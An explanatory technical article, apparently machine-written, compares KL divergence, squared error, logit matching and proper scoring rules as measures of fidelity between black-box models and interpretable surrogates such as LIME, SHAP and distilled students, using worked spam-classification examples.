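# Choosing how to measure the gap between a black-box model and its interpretable surrogate: KL divergence, squared error and the alternatives

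## What is being compared when a simple model is fitted to a black box?

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a more complicated one, such as a deep neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees. People call the complicated model a black box because nobody can follow its arithmetic from input to output, but an analyst can still feed it inputs and record its outputs. The analyst then fits a readable model to those records, such as a linear formula with six terms or a decision tree three levels deep, and uses it to explain the black box.

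The black box's output depends on the task. A classifier usually gives a probability for each class, so a spam filter might give a video comment 0.99 for "spam" and 0.01 for "legitimate". A model that predicts a number, such as a house price, may give a single figure or a predictive distribution, which is a curve of possible prices with a centre and a width. Either way, the surrogate is fitted to these outputs, not the true labels. The example code in *ReasonX* (2026) trains a neural network on the real labels, replaces every label with the network's prediction, and trains a decision tree of depth 3 on those predictions. If the network mistakes a harmless comment for spam, a good surrogate makes the same mistake. Fidelity, the usual word for how closely a surrogate reproduces the black box, is therefore alignment with a learned model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) distinguishes this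 from alignment with the data.

### The objective

Most methods of this kind solve some version of a single minimisation problem:

$$\hat g=\underset{g\in\mathcal G}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathbb E_{z\sim\pi}\big[D\big(f(z),\,g(z)\big)\big]+\lambda\,\Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the black box's output on an input $z$, and $g(z)$ is the surrogate's. The function $D$ turns the gap between the two outputs into a number, the expectation averages that number over inputs drawn from $\pi$, and $\Omega$ adds a charge for complexity, with $\lambda$ as the exchange rate between the two. Anyone who uses the formula has to fill in four things:

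- the surrogate family $\mathcal G$, for instance linear models or shallow trees;
- the locality distribution $\pi$, which supplies the inputs for the comparison, often variations on one case of interest;
- the measure $D$;
- the penalty $\Omega$, for instance the number of non-zero weights or the depth of the tree.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, build the first three into their definition of a local explanation. They prove that eight popular explanation methods all meet this definition using linear surrogates and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write a shorter version, a fidelity term plus a complexity term, which leaves the inputs implicit in the fidelity term. Stating them explicitly helps because a fidelity score means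 little unless readers know which $D$ and which $\pi$ produced it. A surrogate that tracks the black box closely around one patient's record may be far off for the hospital's other patients.

### Ways to measure the gap

Squared error and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are the usual choices for $D$, for reasons that go back to maximum likelihood. Suppose the black box gives a comment a spam probability of 0.9 and the surrogate gives it 0.6. As distributions over "spam" and "legitimate", the black box's output is $p=(0.9,\,0.1)$ and the surrogate's is $q=(0.6,\,0.4)$.

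Neural classifiers usually reach such probabilities in two steps. They first compute a real-valued score for each class, the logit, and then apply the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

Logits of 2.2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The remaining quantities, with natural logarithms throughout, are these:

- Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, is the uncertainty in the black box's own output. Here it is $0.9\times0.105+0.1\times2.303=0.325$.
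- Cross-entropy, $H(p,q)=-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k$, takes the logarithms from the surrogate and the weights from the black box: $0.9\times0.511+0.1\times0.916=0.551$.
- Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$, is the difference between those two, $0.551-0.325=0.226$.
- Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=\sum_k q_k\ln(q_k/p_k)$, averages under the surrogate instead: $0.6\times(-0.405)+0.4\times1.386=0.311$.
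- Squared error on the spam probability is $(0.9-0.6)^2=0.09$, or 0.18 summed over both classes.

The values are on different scales, so 0.09 being smaller than 0.226 is not meaningful. The scale of squared error also depends on which outputs are compared. Squared error is about 3.2 on the spam logits (2.2 for the black box and about 0.4 for the surrogate).

Entropy depends only on the black box, so minimising cross-entropy and minimising forward KL select the same surrogate. But a surrogate that copied the black box perfectly would score 0 on forward KL and 0.325, the black box's entropy, on cross-entropy. Han and colleagues require a valid loss to be zero exactly when the two models match, yet they mention cross-entropy as an example of a loss. When the targets are probabilities, cross-entropy meets that requirement only after the entropy is subtracted.

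### LIME, the standard local surrogate

The best-known instance of the objective is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers citing it by January 2025. LIME explains one prediction at a time. For example, an online textbook chapter, *LIME*, uses it to explain why a deep decision tree classifies the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" as spam.

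LIME first rewrites the comment as a row of seven ones, one for each word, counting the smiley. It makes variations by switching some of the ones to zero at random, which deletes those words, and queries the black box for the spam probability of each variation. Variations closer to the original get more weight. The chapter lists five:

| Words kept | Black box's spam probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
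| For, Song, visit, ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Christmas, Song, visit, my, ;) | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| For, visit, my, channel!, ;) | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| For, Song, visit, my, channel!, ;) | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Christmas, Song, visit, ;) | 0.17 | 0.57 |

A linear model $g$ then takes the zeros and ones, $z'$, as its input, and LIME chooses its weights to minimise

$$\sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

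where $d$ is a distance from the original instance $x$ and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off. (The chapter's table uses a simpler weight, the share of words kept.) The penalty $\Omega$ is a hard cap: it is zero for a model with at most $K$ non-zero weights and infinite for any other. An exact search under that cap is intractable. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore pick the $K$ words with the Lasso, a linear regression whose penalty drives many weights to zero, and then compute the weights of the chosen words by least squares. The public software adds a mild ridge penalty on large weights, which *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) treats as negligible.

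In these five rows, only the word "channel!" affects the predicted probability. With $K=1$, the best linear model is 0.17, plus 0.82 if "channel!" is present, and it reproduces every row exactly. The chapter reports a weight of 6.18 for "channel!", which cannot be a change in probability. It is the difference between the logits of 0.99 and 0.17, which are 4.595 and −1.586. So the chapter's surrogate is linear in the logit, whereas the original method's is linear in the probability, which is why the word's weight is 6.18 rather than 0.82.

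LIME's loss compares two numbers rather than two distributions. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the core procedure as regression, with $f$ set to the probability of a single chosen class when the model is a classifier. A classifier with ten classes therefore needs ten separate explanations. A linear $g$ can also produce values outside the range 0 to 1. Squared error is still defined for a predicted "probability" of 1.2, but KL divergence is not. Replacing squared error with KL divergence therefore means changing the surrogate family too, for example to logistic regression, as in the KL-based variant of LIME in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections* (Peltola, 2018).

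The random deletions and the weights together define a single locality distribution, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) prove in *S-LIME*. The probability of each variation under this distribution is its chance of being drawn times its weight, divided by the total of these products over all variations. The average squared error under this distribution equals LIME's expected loss up to a constant factor, so the two have the same minimiser. LIME is therefore the general objective with $D$ set to squared error.

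For tabular data the distribution is more elaborate. By default LIME divides each numerical column into four bins and generates new rows by picking bins at random, then drawing a value within each. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each new value falls in the same bin as the original. The user can also choose the kernel width $\sigma$, and this choice can overturn the result. Gaudel and colleagues explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset, with the binning turned off. When they lowered $\sigma$ from the default of 0.75 to 0.1, every coefficient in the explanation became zero, because nearly all the sample weight had moved onto the original instance and a constant fits a single point exactly.

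### Global surrogates

A global surrogate comes from the same objective with $\pi$ spread over the whole population of inputs. An early example is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm, from *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree from a neural network's classifications. Because the network can classify any input, TREPAN can generate new examples wherever a branch of the tree has too few. The penalty is again a cap, here 15 internal nodes. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity by label agreement, the share of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same class. It ranged from 85.7% on a DNA task to 95.9% on congressional voting records.

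TREPAN's heart-disease results show the difference between imitating a model and learning from the data. Its tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and had an accuracy of 81.8%. The network's accuracy was 84.5%, and a conventional decision tree trained on the true labels reached 71.0%.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, make the choice of $\pi$ explicit. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training inputs and draw new inputs from it as they grow the tree. They argue for a global surrogate partly because a single tree can expose a fault in the whole model, whereas local explanations require a data scientist to check each prediction separately.

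A surrogate is harder to fit when it has to serve a larger region. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call the size of that region "coverage" and trade it off against fidelity and complexity. In one experiment the black box was a neural network that separates two interleaved crescents of points, and the surrogate was a logistic regression fitted inside a circle around one point. As they shrank the circle from its widest setting, fidelity rose and then levelled off, and the weight on the first feature went from positive to negative. Whether a feature appears to count for or against the class can therefore depend on the region, even when the black box and the fitting method stay the same. Making the region very small doesn't solve the problem, because the surrogate then describes too little of the black box's behaviour to be much use. At the other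 extreme, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth away regimes in which the black box behaves differently.

### Why the measure matters

Forward KL, reverse KL and squared error on the probabilities are all proper divergences, meaning that they are never negative and are zero only when the two outputs are identical. So if the family $\mathcal G$ contains the black box and the comparison covers all the inputs, minimising $D$ recovers the black box whichever of the three is used.

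A surrogate can sometimes match its black box exactly. Vidal and Ferry describe "born-again trees", single decision trees that give the same output as an entire forest on every possible input. Their algorithm finds the smallest such tree, which is an NP-hard problem. A surrogate small enough to read rarely matches the black box exactly. Gaudel and colleagues report that in their wine example LIME's surrogate accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the black box's output. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the local fidelity of both linear and ordinary tree surrogates fell sharply as the neural network being explained gained layers. Han and colleagues prove that however well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error that any member of its family could achieve over the whole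 input space.

The residual divergence is the gap that remains after the best surrogate in the family has been found. When it is above zero, which surrogate is best can depend on the measure. The five spam comments show this. If the surrogate may use the word "channel!", every proper divergence leads to the same model, with a gap of zero. If it may use no words, it has to give all five variations the same spam probability. Squared error and forward KL both put that probability at 0.55, the weighted average of the black box's outputs. Reverse KL averages the logits instead and gives 0.78. The absolute difference gives 0.17, the weighted median, because the variations without "channel!" carry 54% of the weight. With the same black box, inputs and surrogate family, the surrogate therefore rates spam and legitimate as about equally likely under squared error and forward KL, spam as more likely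 under reverse KL, and legitimate as more likely under the absolute difference.

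## Why are KL divergence and squared error the usual choices?

Most analysts who fit a surrogate use KL divergence or squared error without comparing them with alternatives. Both measures come from ordinary statistical estimation, so standard software can minimise them. For linear surrogates, there is also a formula for the coefficients that minimise squared error. Most of these reasons come from statisticians' work on fitting models to data, and some are weaker when the data are another model's predictions.

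### Forward KL as maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a model to data: choose the model that gives the observed outcomes the highest probability. To apply it to a surrogate, treat the black box as a source of random labels. At an input $z$, draw a label $y$ from the black box's probabilities $p$ and look up the log-probability that the surrogate gives to that label, $\ln q_y$. The average over many draws is

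$$\sum_k p_k\ln q_k=\sum_k p_k\ln p_k-\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}=-H(p)-\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ does not depend on the surrogate, so the surrogate that maximizes expected log-likelihood, averaged over the inputs, also minimizes average forward KL.

For the comment that the black box gives a spam probability of 0.9 and the surrogate gives 0.6, 100 labels drawn from the black box would include, on average, 90 "spam" and 10 "legitimate". The surrogate's log-likelihood for those labels is $90\ln0.6+10\ln0.4=-55.1$, while an exact copy of the black box would get $-32.5$. The difference of 22.6 is 100 times the forward KL of 0.226.

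In practice, there is no need to draw the labels. A logistic regression routine that accepts row weights can take each variation of the comment twice, once labelled "spam" and once labelled "legitimate", with each row weighted by the black box's probability for that label (say, 0.9 and 0.1) times the locality weight. The ordinary maximum-likelihood fit is then the logistic surrogate with the smallest forward KL. Classifiers learn from true labels in the same way. *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* (2020) derives the usual cross-entropy training loss by minimising the KL divergence from the observed labels to the model. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework* (Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues, 2019) fits interpretable surrogates using a locality-weighted forward KL plus a complexity penalty, and notes that standard tools can solve the problem. Reverse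 KL can't be minimised this way. It averages under the surrogate and needs the black box's log-probabilities, so labels drawn from the black box are not enough.

The likelihood argument is weaker for fitting surrogates than for fitting models to data. Statisticians value maximum likelihood largely because it uses scarce observations efficiently when the true process belongs to the model family. A surrogate family deliberately excludes the black box, and the analyst can usually query the black box as often as the budget allows. The remaining reasons are convenience and the clear meaning of forward KL, which is the average log-probability lost per outcome when the surrogate is used to predict the black box's labels.

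### Squared error as the Gaussian case

For a black box that predicts a number, suppose both models give a Gaussian (bell-shaped) predictive distribution with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The black box centres its curve on $f$ and the surrogate on $g$. The normalising constants cancel in the log-ratio, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=\frac{(y-g)^2-(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

When $y$ comes from the black box, the average of $(y-f)^2$ is $\sigma^2$ and the average of $(y-g)^2$ is $\sigma^2+(f-g)^2$. Subtracting gives

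$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)=\frac{(f-g)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

If the variance is the same for all inputs, the factor $1/(2\sigma^2)$ is constant, so minimising KL is the same as minimising squared error. If the variance differs between inputs, the two can favour different surrogates. For example, if the black box predicts a house price of 300 (in thousands) and the surrogate predicts 310, the squared error is 100 whatever the variance. The KL divergence is 0.125 if both curves have a standard deviation of 20, and 2 if both have a standard deviation of 5. Fitting by KL therefore makes the surrogate follow the black box most closely where the black box's variance is smallest, while plain squared error weights all inputs equally.

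LIME applies squared error to a probability, for which Gaussian error is a stranger assumption. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues make this assumption explicit in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2021). They model the black box's output on a variation $z$ as the linear surrogate's output plus a Gaussian error with variance $\sigma^2/\pi_x(z)$, where $\pi_x(z)$ is the locality weight. The log-density of that error contains the term $-\pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2/2\sigma^2$, so minimizing LIME's weighted squared error maximizes a likelihood that allows larger errors on variations far from the original. They also add a mild prior on the coefficients, and the posterior mean is then the ordinary LIME explanation.

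Treating the error as Gaussian gives a credible interval for each coefficient. With 100 variations, Slack and colleagues' 95% intervals for LIME covered the reference coefficients between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. The reference was LIME's own fit with 10,000 variations, so the experiment tested whether the Gaussian model accounts for sampling noise, not whether squared error is a good measure of the gap. A black box usually gives the same answer to the same input, and the "error" is whatever a linear formula cannot express, such as two words that matter only together. Slack and colleagues prove that more variations make the coefficients more certain but leave that misfit in place.

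### Proper scoring rules

Squared error on probabilities is better justified as a proper scoring rule than by assuming Gaussian noise. A scoring rule grades a probability forecast after the outcome is known, as when a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is graded the next day. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes $p$ gets the best expected grade by reporting $p$. To grade a surrogate, we draw the outcomes from the black box's predicted probabilities. An exact copy of the black box then gets the best expected grade, and the amount by which the surrogate's expected grade is worse measures the gap between the two models.

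The log score assigns a penalty of $-\ln q_y$ when class $y$ occurs. The expected penalty is the cross-entropy $H(p,q)$, which equals $H(p)$ for an exact copy of the black box. Forward KL is the difference, $H(p,q) - H(p)$.

The Brier score charges the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, $\sum_k(q_k-\mathbf 1[y=k])^2$, where $\mathbf 1[y=k]$ is 1 if class $k$ occurred and 0 otherwise. This indicator has mean $p_k$ and variance $p_k(1-p_k)$, so

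$$\mathbb E_{y\sim p}\sum_k\big(q_k-\mathbf 1[y=k]\big)^2=\sum_k(q_k-p_k)^2+\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

An exact copy's expected Brier score is just the second sum, so the surrogate's excess over it is the squared error on the probabilities. With $p=(0.9,0.1)$ and $q=(0.6,0.4)$, the surrogate's expected score is 0.36 and the copy's is 0.18. The difference of 0.18 is the squared error summed over both classes.

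Because of this property, an analyst gets the same surrogate, apart from sampling noise, whether the black box returns probabilities or only labels drawn from them. Absolute error lacks this property. If labels are sampled with $p=0.9$, the expected absolute error is 0.18 for a surrogate that outputs 0.9 and 0.10 for one that outputs 1. Absolute error would therefore push the surrogate to be more certain than the black box.

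Many other measures also come from proper scores, because every strictly convex function of the probabilities generates a proper score and a corresponding divergence. The log score stands out because, with three or more classes, it is essentially the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the class that occurred. The Brier score is attractive because it never exceeds 2, whereas the log score has no upper limit.

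### Least squares and the Shapley values

If the surrogate is linear, squared error has a large computational advantage. Put the variations in the rows of a matrix $Z$, the black box's outputs in a vector $Y$ and the locality weights on the diagonal of a matrix $W$. The best coefficients are

$$\hat\phi=(Z^\top WZ)^{-1}Z^\top WY$$

provided the inverse exists. (Slack and colleagues give the version with a ridge penalty, which adds the identity matrix inside the inverse.) The coefficients are linear in the outputs $Y$, so the explanation of the average of two black boxes is the average of their explanations. A logistic surrogate fitted by forward KL has no such formula. Software has to find it by repeated approximation, which is quick for a model small enough to read but gives up the linearity.

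With the right weights, the formula also produces the Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP explanation method on this rule. The players are the $d$ features of the input, and $v(S)$ is the black box's output when it has only the features in the set $S$, with something filled in for the rest. Feature $i$ receives the average change in $v$ when it joins the others, taken over all orders of joining:

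$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{r}\Big(v(B_r\text{ with }i)-v(B_r)\Big)$$

Here $r$ runs over the $d!$ possible orders, and $B_r$ is the set of features that join before $i$ in order $r$. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive explanation with three properties: the contributions and the baseline add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

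They also show how to get the same numbers by regression, in a method called KernelSHAP. It solves

$$\min_\beta\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Big(\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i-v(S)\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

under two constraints: $\beta_0=v(\varnothing)$, and the coefficients must add up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$, where $D$ is the full set of features. The solution is exactly $\beta_i=\phi_i$. The weights look odd next to LIME's. For a seven-word comment, a variation with one word gets 0.143, the same as a variation with six, and those with three or four words get 0.014. LIME's weights rise steadily with the number of words kept. Lundberg and Lee observe that LIME's heuristic choices do not recover the Shapley values, and that recovery depends on the loss, the weights and the penalty together.

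In a two-word example, minimizing squared error gives the Shapley values. Suppose the black box gives a comment a spam probability of 0.05 with neither word, 0.05 with "visit" alone, 0.50 with "channel!" alone and 0.90 with both. "Visit" adds nothing if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.20. "Channel!" adds 0.45 or 0.85, so its value is 0.65. In the regression, the two one-word variations have equal weight and alone would give coefficients of 0 and 0.45, but the constraint requires the coefficients to total 0.85. Squared error splits the missing 0.40 evenly, which again gives 0.20 and 0.65.

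If forward KL replaces squared error and everything else stays the same, the coefficients become 0.188 and 0.662. No fixed set of weights corrects this in general. Recovering the Shapley values here would require giving "visit" alone about 0.89 times the weight of "channel!" alone, but if the two words swapped roles in the black box, the weights would have to be swapped too. Absolute error has no unique solution, because every split of the missing 0.40 between the two words is equally good. The regression therefore doesn't generally recover the Shapley values under other losses, though an analyst can still compute them directly by averaging over the orders in which the words are added.

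*Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (Faigle and Grabisch, 2016) explains why squared error fits so well here. It proves that every least-squares problem with linear constraints divides the credit linearly in $v$, and that every linear rule for dividing credit comes from some least-squares problem. The Shapley value is one such rule. Another is the Banzhaf value, which counts all sets of players equally and comes from an unconstrained fit with equal weights. The squared loss makes the rule linear, and the weights and constraints determine which linear rule it is. Faigle and Grabisch trace the Shapley case to Charnes and colleagues in 1988, long before SHAP. A 2025 thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives a formal proof of Lundberg and Lee's version.

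An exact fit requires the black box's output for all $2^d$ sets of features, so KernelSHAP samples them. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) use the closed form to work out the size of the sampling error. They construct an unbiased version of the estimator whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. In 250 runs on a census-income prediction, almost all the original version's error was variance rather than bias, and its variance was lower than the unbiased version's, so they recommend keeping the original. Pairing each sampled set with its complement speeds up both versions. Having this error analysis is another benefit of squared error, since an analyst would have to redo it for a different loss.

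None of this determines what $v$ should be. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on how it fills in the missing features. By default it takes them from a fixed reference, which amounts to assuming that the features are independent. $v$ also depends on the scale of the model's output. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) explains models that return a decision in a single pass and often assign it a probability close to 1. At such probabilities, a large change in the log-odds barely changes the probability. For example, a rise of 4.6 in the log-odds can take the probability from 0.99 only to 0.9999. The paper therefore runs KernelSHAP on the log-odds, which it computes from the same queries, and reports that this was necessary to recover features that act jointly or duplicate each other. The loss is still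 squared error, so the results are still Shapley values, but of a different game. Changing the scale can also change how the features rank, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) illustrates by explaining one model on both scales.

### Matching logits instead of probabilities

Log-odds are the two-class case of logits, and squared error on logits is the main alternative to KL divergence in distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) used squared error on logits to train neural networks with a single hidden layer to imitate deep ones. In its example, a teacher assigns probabilities of about 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999 to three classes. A student that minimises cross-entropy on these probabilities can neglect the first two classes almost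 entirely. The teacher's logits are 10, 20 and 30, so a student trained on them has to learn how the two unlikely classes compare.

*Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014) reports that logit regression beat both KL divergence and squared error on probabilities. On a speech-recognition test, a shallow network with 400,000 hidden units had an error rate of 23.6% when trained on the true labels and 20.0% when trained on the teacher's logits. The teacher, an ensemble of nine networks, had an error rate of 18.5%. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) later used logit matching for explanation, arguing that converting logits to probabilities loses information.

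Some of the information in logits is of no use to a surrogate. Ba and Caruana note that logits of −10, 0 and 10 produce the same probabilities as 10, 20 and 30, and they count the student's ability to tell these cases apart as an advantage of using logits. But the two cases are identical for someone explaining the black box's predictions. Subtracting the average from each set of logits removes the difference, and an analyst can compute these centred logits from the probabilities alone by taking logarithms and subtracting their average.

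Squared error on logits fails when the black box returns a probability of exactly zero, as a forest does when no tree votes for a class. The analyst must then substitute a small number, and the result depends on which one, since $\ln 0.001$ is −6.9 and $\ln 0.000001$ is −13.8. Squared error on logits also doesn't come from a proper scoring rule. For the five spam comments, it gives a constant of 0.78, the same as reverse KL, rather than 0.55.

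### The high-temperature limit

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, connected the two approaches. They wanted the student to learn from the teacher's small probabilities that, for example, one handwritten 2 looks a little like a 3 and another a little like a 7. Their method divides both models' logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which flattens the probabilities, and then minimises the cross-entropy between the two distributions.

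Write $a_k$ for the teacher's logits, $b_k$ for the student's and $K$ for the number of classes. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to one of the student's logits is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)}{\partial b_k}=\frac1T\,(q_k-p_k)$$

When $T$ is much larger than the logits, $e^{a_k/T}$ is close to $1+a_k/T$. Substituting this into the softmax gives

$$p_k\approx\frac1K+\frac{a_k-\bar a}{KT},\qquad q_k\approx\frac1K+\frac{b_k-\bar b}{KT}$$

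where the bars denote averages over the classes. The slope is then approximately $\frac{1}{KT^2}\big[(b_k-\bar b)-(a_k-\bar a)\big]$. It shrinks as $1/T^2$, which is why Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with a loss on the true labels. The function with this slope, after that multiplication, is

$$T^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac1{2K}\sum_k\big[(a_k-\bar a)-(b_k-\bar b)\big]^2$$

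At high temperature, then, KL divergence turns into squared error on centred logits. For spam probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, $T^2\,\mathrm{KL}$ is 0.226 at a temperature of 1, 0.341 at 2, 0.391 at 5 and 0.4006 at 20, approaching a limit of 0.4013.

Hinton and colleagues assumed that both models' logits average zero on every input, which makes the centring unnecessary. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, argue that the two averages only need to be equal at the start of training. They reason that training doesn't change the average logit, because the slopes above sum to zero over the classes. However, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, found that in trained networks the student's logit sum moved further from zero at higher temperatures.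 Chen and colleagues' argument would hold if training adjusted each logit directly, but training a network adjusts weights that all inputs share, so the average can drift.

Kim and colleagues treat the drift as an obstacle to matching the teacher's logits. The drift is harmless for a surrogate that only has to reproduce predictions, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

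### Which loss produced better students

At the other extreme, Kim and colleagues show that as the temperature approaches zero, the suitably rescaled slope depends only on each model's top class. It is zero when the two models agree on that class, whatever their other probabilities are. Raising the temperature therefore shifts KL from matching labels towards matching logits.

They tested the whole range on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The teacher was an image network with a test accuracy of 78.88%, and the students learned only from its outputs. The students are named by depth and then width, and the teacher was a 28-4 in the same notation. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

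| Student | True labels only | KL, $T=1$ | KL, $T=5$ | KL, $T=20$ | KL, $T\to\infty$ | Squared error on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-2 | 72.68 | 72.90 | 74.88 | 75.15 | 75.51 | 75.54 |
| 16-4 | 77.28 | 76.93 | 78.65 | 78.84 | 78.61 | 79.03 |
| 28-2 | 75.12 | 74.88 | 76.60 | 77.28 | 76.86 | 77.28 |
| 28-4 | 78.88 | 78.01 | 79.36 | 79.72 | 79.61 | 79.79 |
| 40-6 | 79.11 | 79.69 | 79.87 | 79.82 | 79.80 | 80.25 |

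For every student, squared error on logits came first or tied for first, but most of the improvement came from moving away from $T=1$. Squared error beat KL at its best temperature by at most about 0.3 points, a gap small enough that another random start might reverse it.

The ranking reversed in two other experiments by Kim and colleagues. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, a student trained with KL at a temperature of 20 reached 77.52% accuracy. Logit matching gave 75.84%, less than the 76.28% reached by a student trained without a teacher. With a poorly trained CIFAR-100 teacher, KL at a temperature of 0.5 gave 52.07% and logit matching gave 49.20%.

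Hinton and colleagues suggested that matching a teacher's very negative logits wastes a student's capacity, because the teacher's training hardly constrains them and they may be mostly noise. Their results on handwritten digits fit this account. All temperatures above 8 worked about equally well when the student had at least 300 units in each of its two hidden layers, but temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly best when it had only 30 per layer. A readable surrogate is usually smaller still, so full logit matching may not suit it.

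Later studies disagree on the best temperature. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tried values from 0.5 to 10 on language models and found that 1 worked best at every model size, with worse results above 3. The paper attributes this to text usually having many valid continuations, so the teacher's original probabilities already hold the useful information. For image-style classification, *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026) found that surprisingly large values did best across many networks and datasets in a common setting. *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation* (2026) questions using one fixed value, since the same temperature leaves some of the teacher's outputs nearly certain and flattens others. In language-model work, the choice of measure is often practical. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM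 Distillation* (2026) keeps to KL on the output probabilities because it recovers accuracy well and is simple to implement.

### Accuracy is not fidelity

Nearly all of these comparisons rank losses by the student's accuracy rather than by how closely it follows the teacher. In the CIFAR-100 table, a perfect copy of the teacher would score 78.88%. Three of the students trained on its logits scored higher, so they must have disagreed with it on some images and been right more often than it was on those images. Such disagreement is a defect in a model meant to explain the teacher, even though it would be welcome in a replacement. Kim and colleagues also measured the distance between the two models' logits on the training images. It was smallest for the students trained by squared error on logits, as expected, since their training loss measures the same distance.

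*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often predicted quite differently from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly, so a large gap does not always mean the surrogate family is too small. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's performance.

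Verbii and Lee (2026), in *The Distributional View of Knowledge Distillation*, found that the correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and the student's quality can change sign. They distilled small language models with several losses, always combined with training on the true text, and measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts held-out text better. In their smaller pair of models, the teacher was barely better than a student trained without it. Forward KL raised the share of words on which the student's top choice matched the teacher's from 52.8% to 55.0%, but worsened perplexity from 10.8 to 11.9. In the larger pair, the teacher was clearly better, and students that agreed with it more tended to predict the text better.

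In the larger pair, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, gave the best quality, with a perplexity of 9.9 against 10.6 for forward KL. But forward KL agreed most often with the teacher's top choice in both pairs, 48.8% of the time in the larger one against 48.4% for Jensen–Shannon.

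## Which errors does each measure punish most?

The measure determines which of two imperfect surrogates counts as closer to the black box. One may misjudge the probabilities of common classes, while the other gets those nearly right but gives a rare class almost no probability.

### A common class or a rare one

Suppose a black box sorts comments into "legitimate", "spam" and "threatening", and gives one comment the probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). Surrogate A gives (0.80, 0.19, 0.01), which moves 0.10 from "legitimate" to "spam". Surrogate B gives (0.909, 0.09099, 0.00001). B is within one percentage point of the black box on every class, but its probability for "threatening" is a thousandth of the black box's.

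Forward KL takes its weights from the black box:

$$\text{A:}\quad 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}+0.09\ln\frac{0.09}{0.19}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01}=0.1060-0.0672+0=0.0388$$

$$\text{B:}\quad 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.909}+0.09\ln\frac{0.09}{0.09099}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.00001}=-0.0090-0.0010+0.0691=0.0591$$

Reverse KL inverts the ratios and uses the surrogate's probabilities as weights. The three terms are −0.09423, 0.14197 and 0 for A, and 0.00904, 0.00100 and −0.00007 for B.

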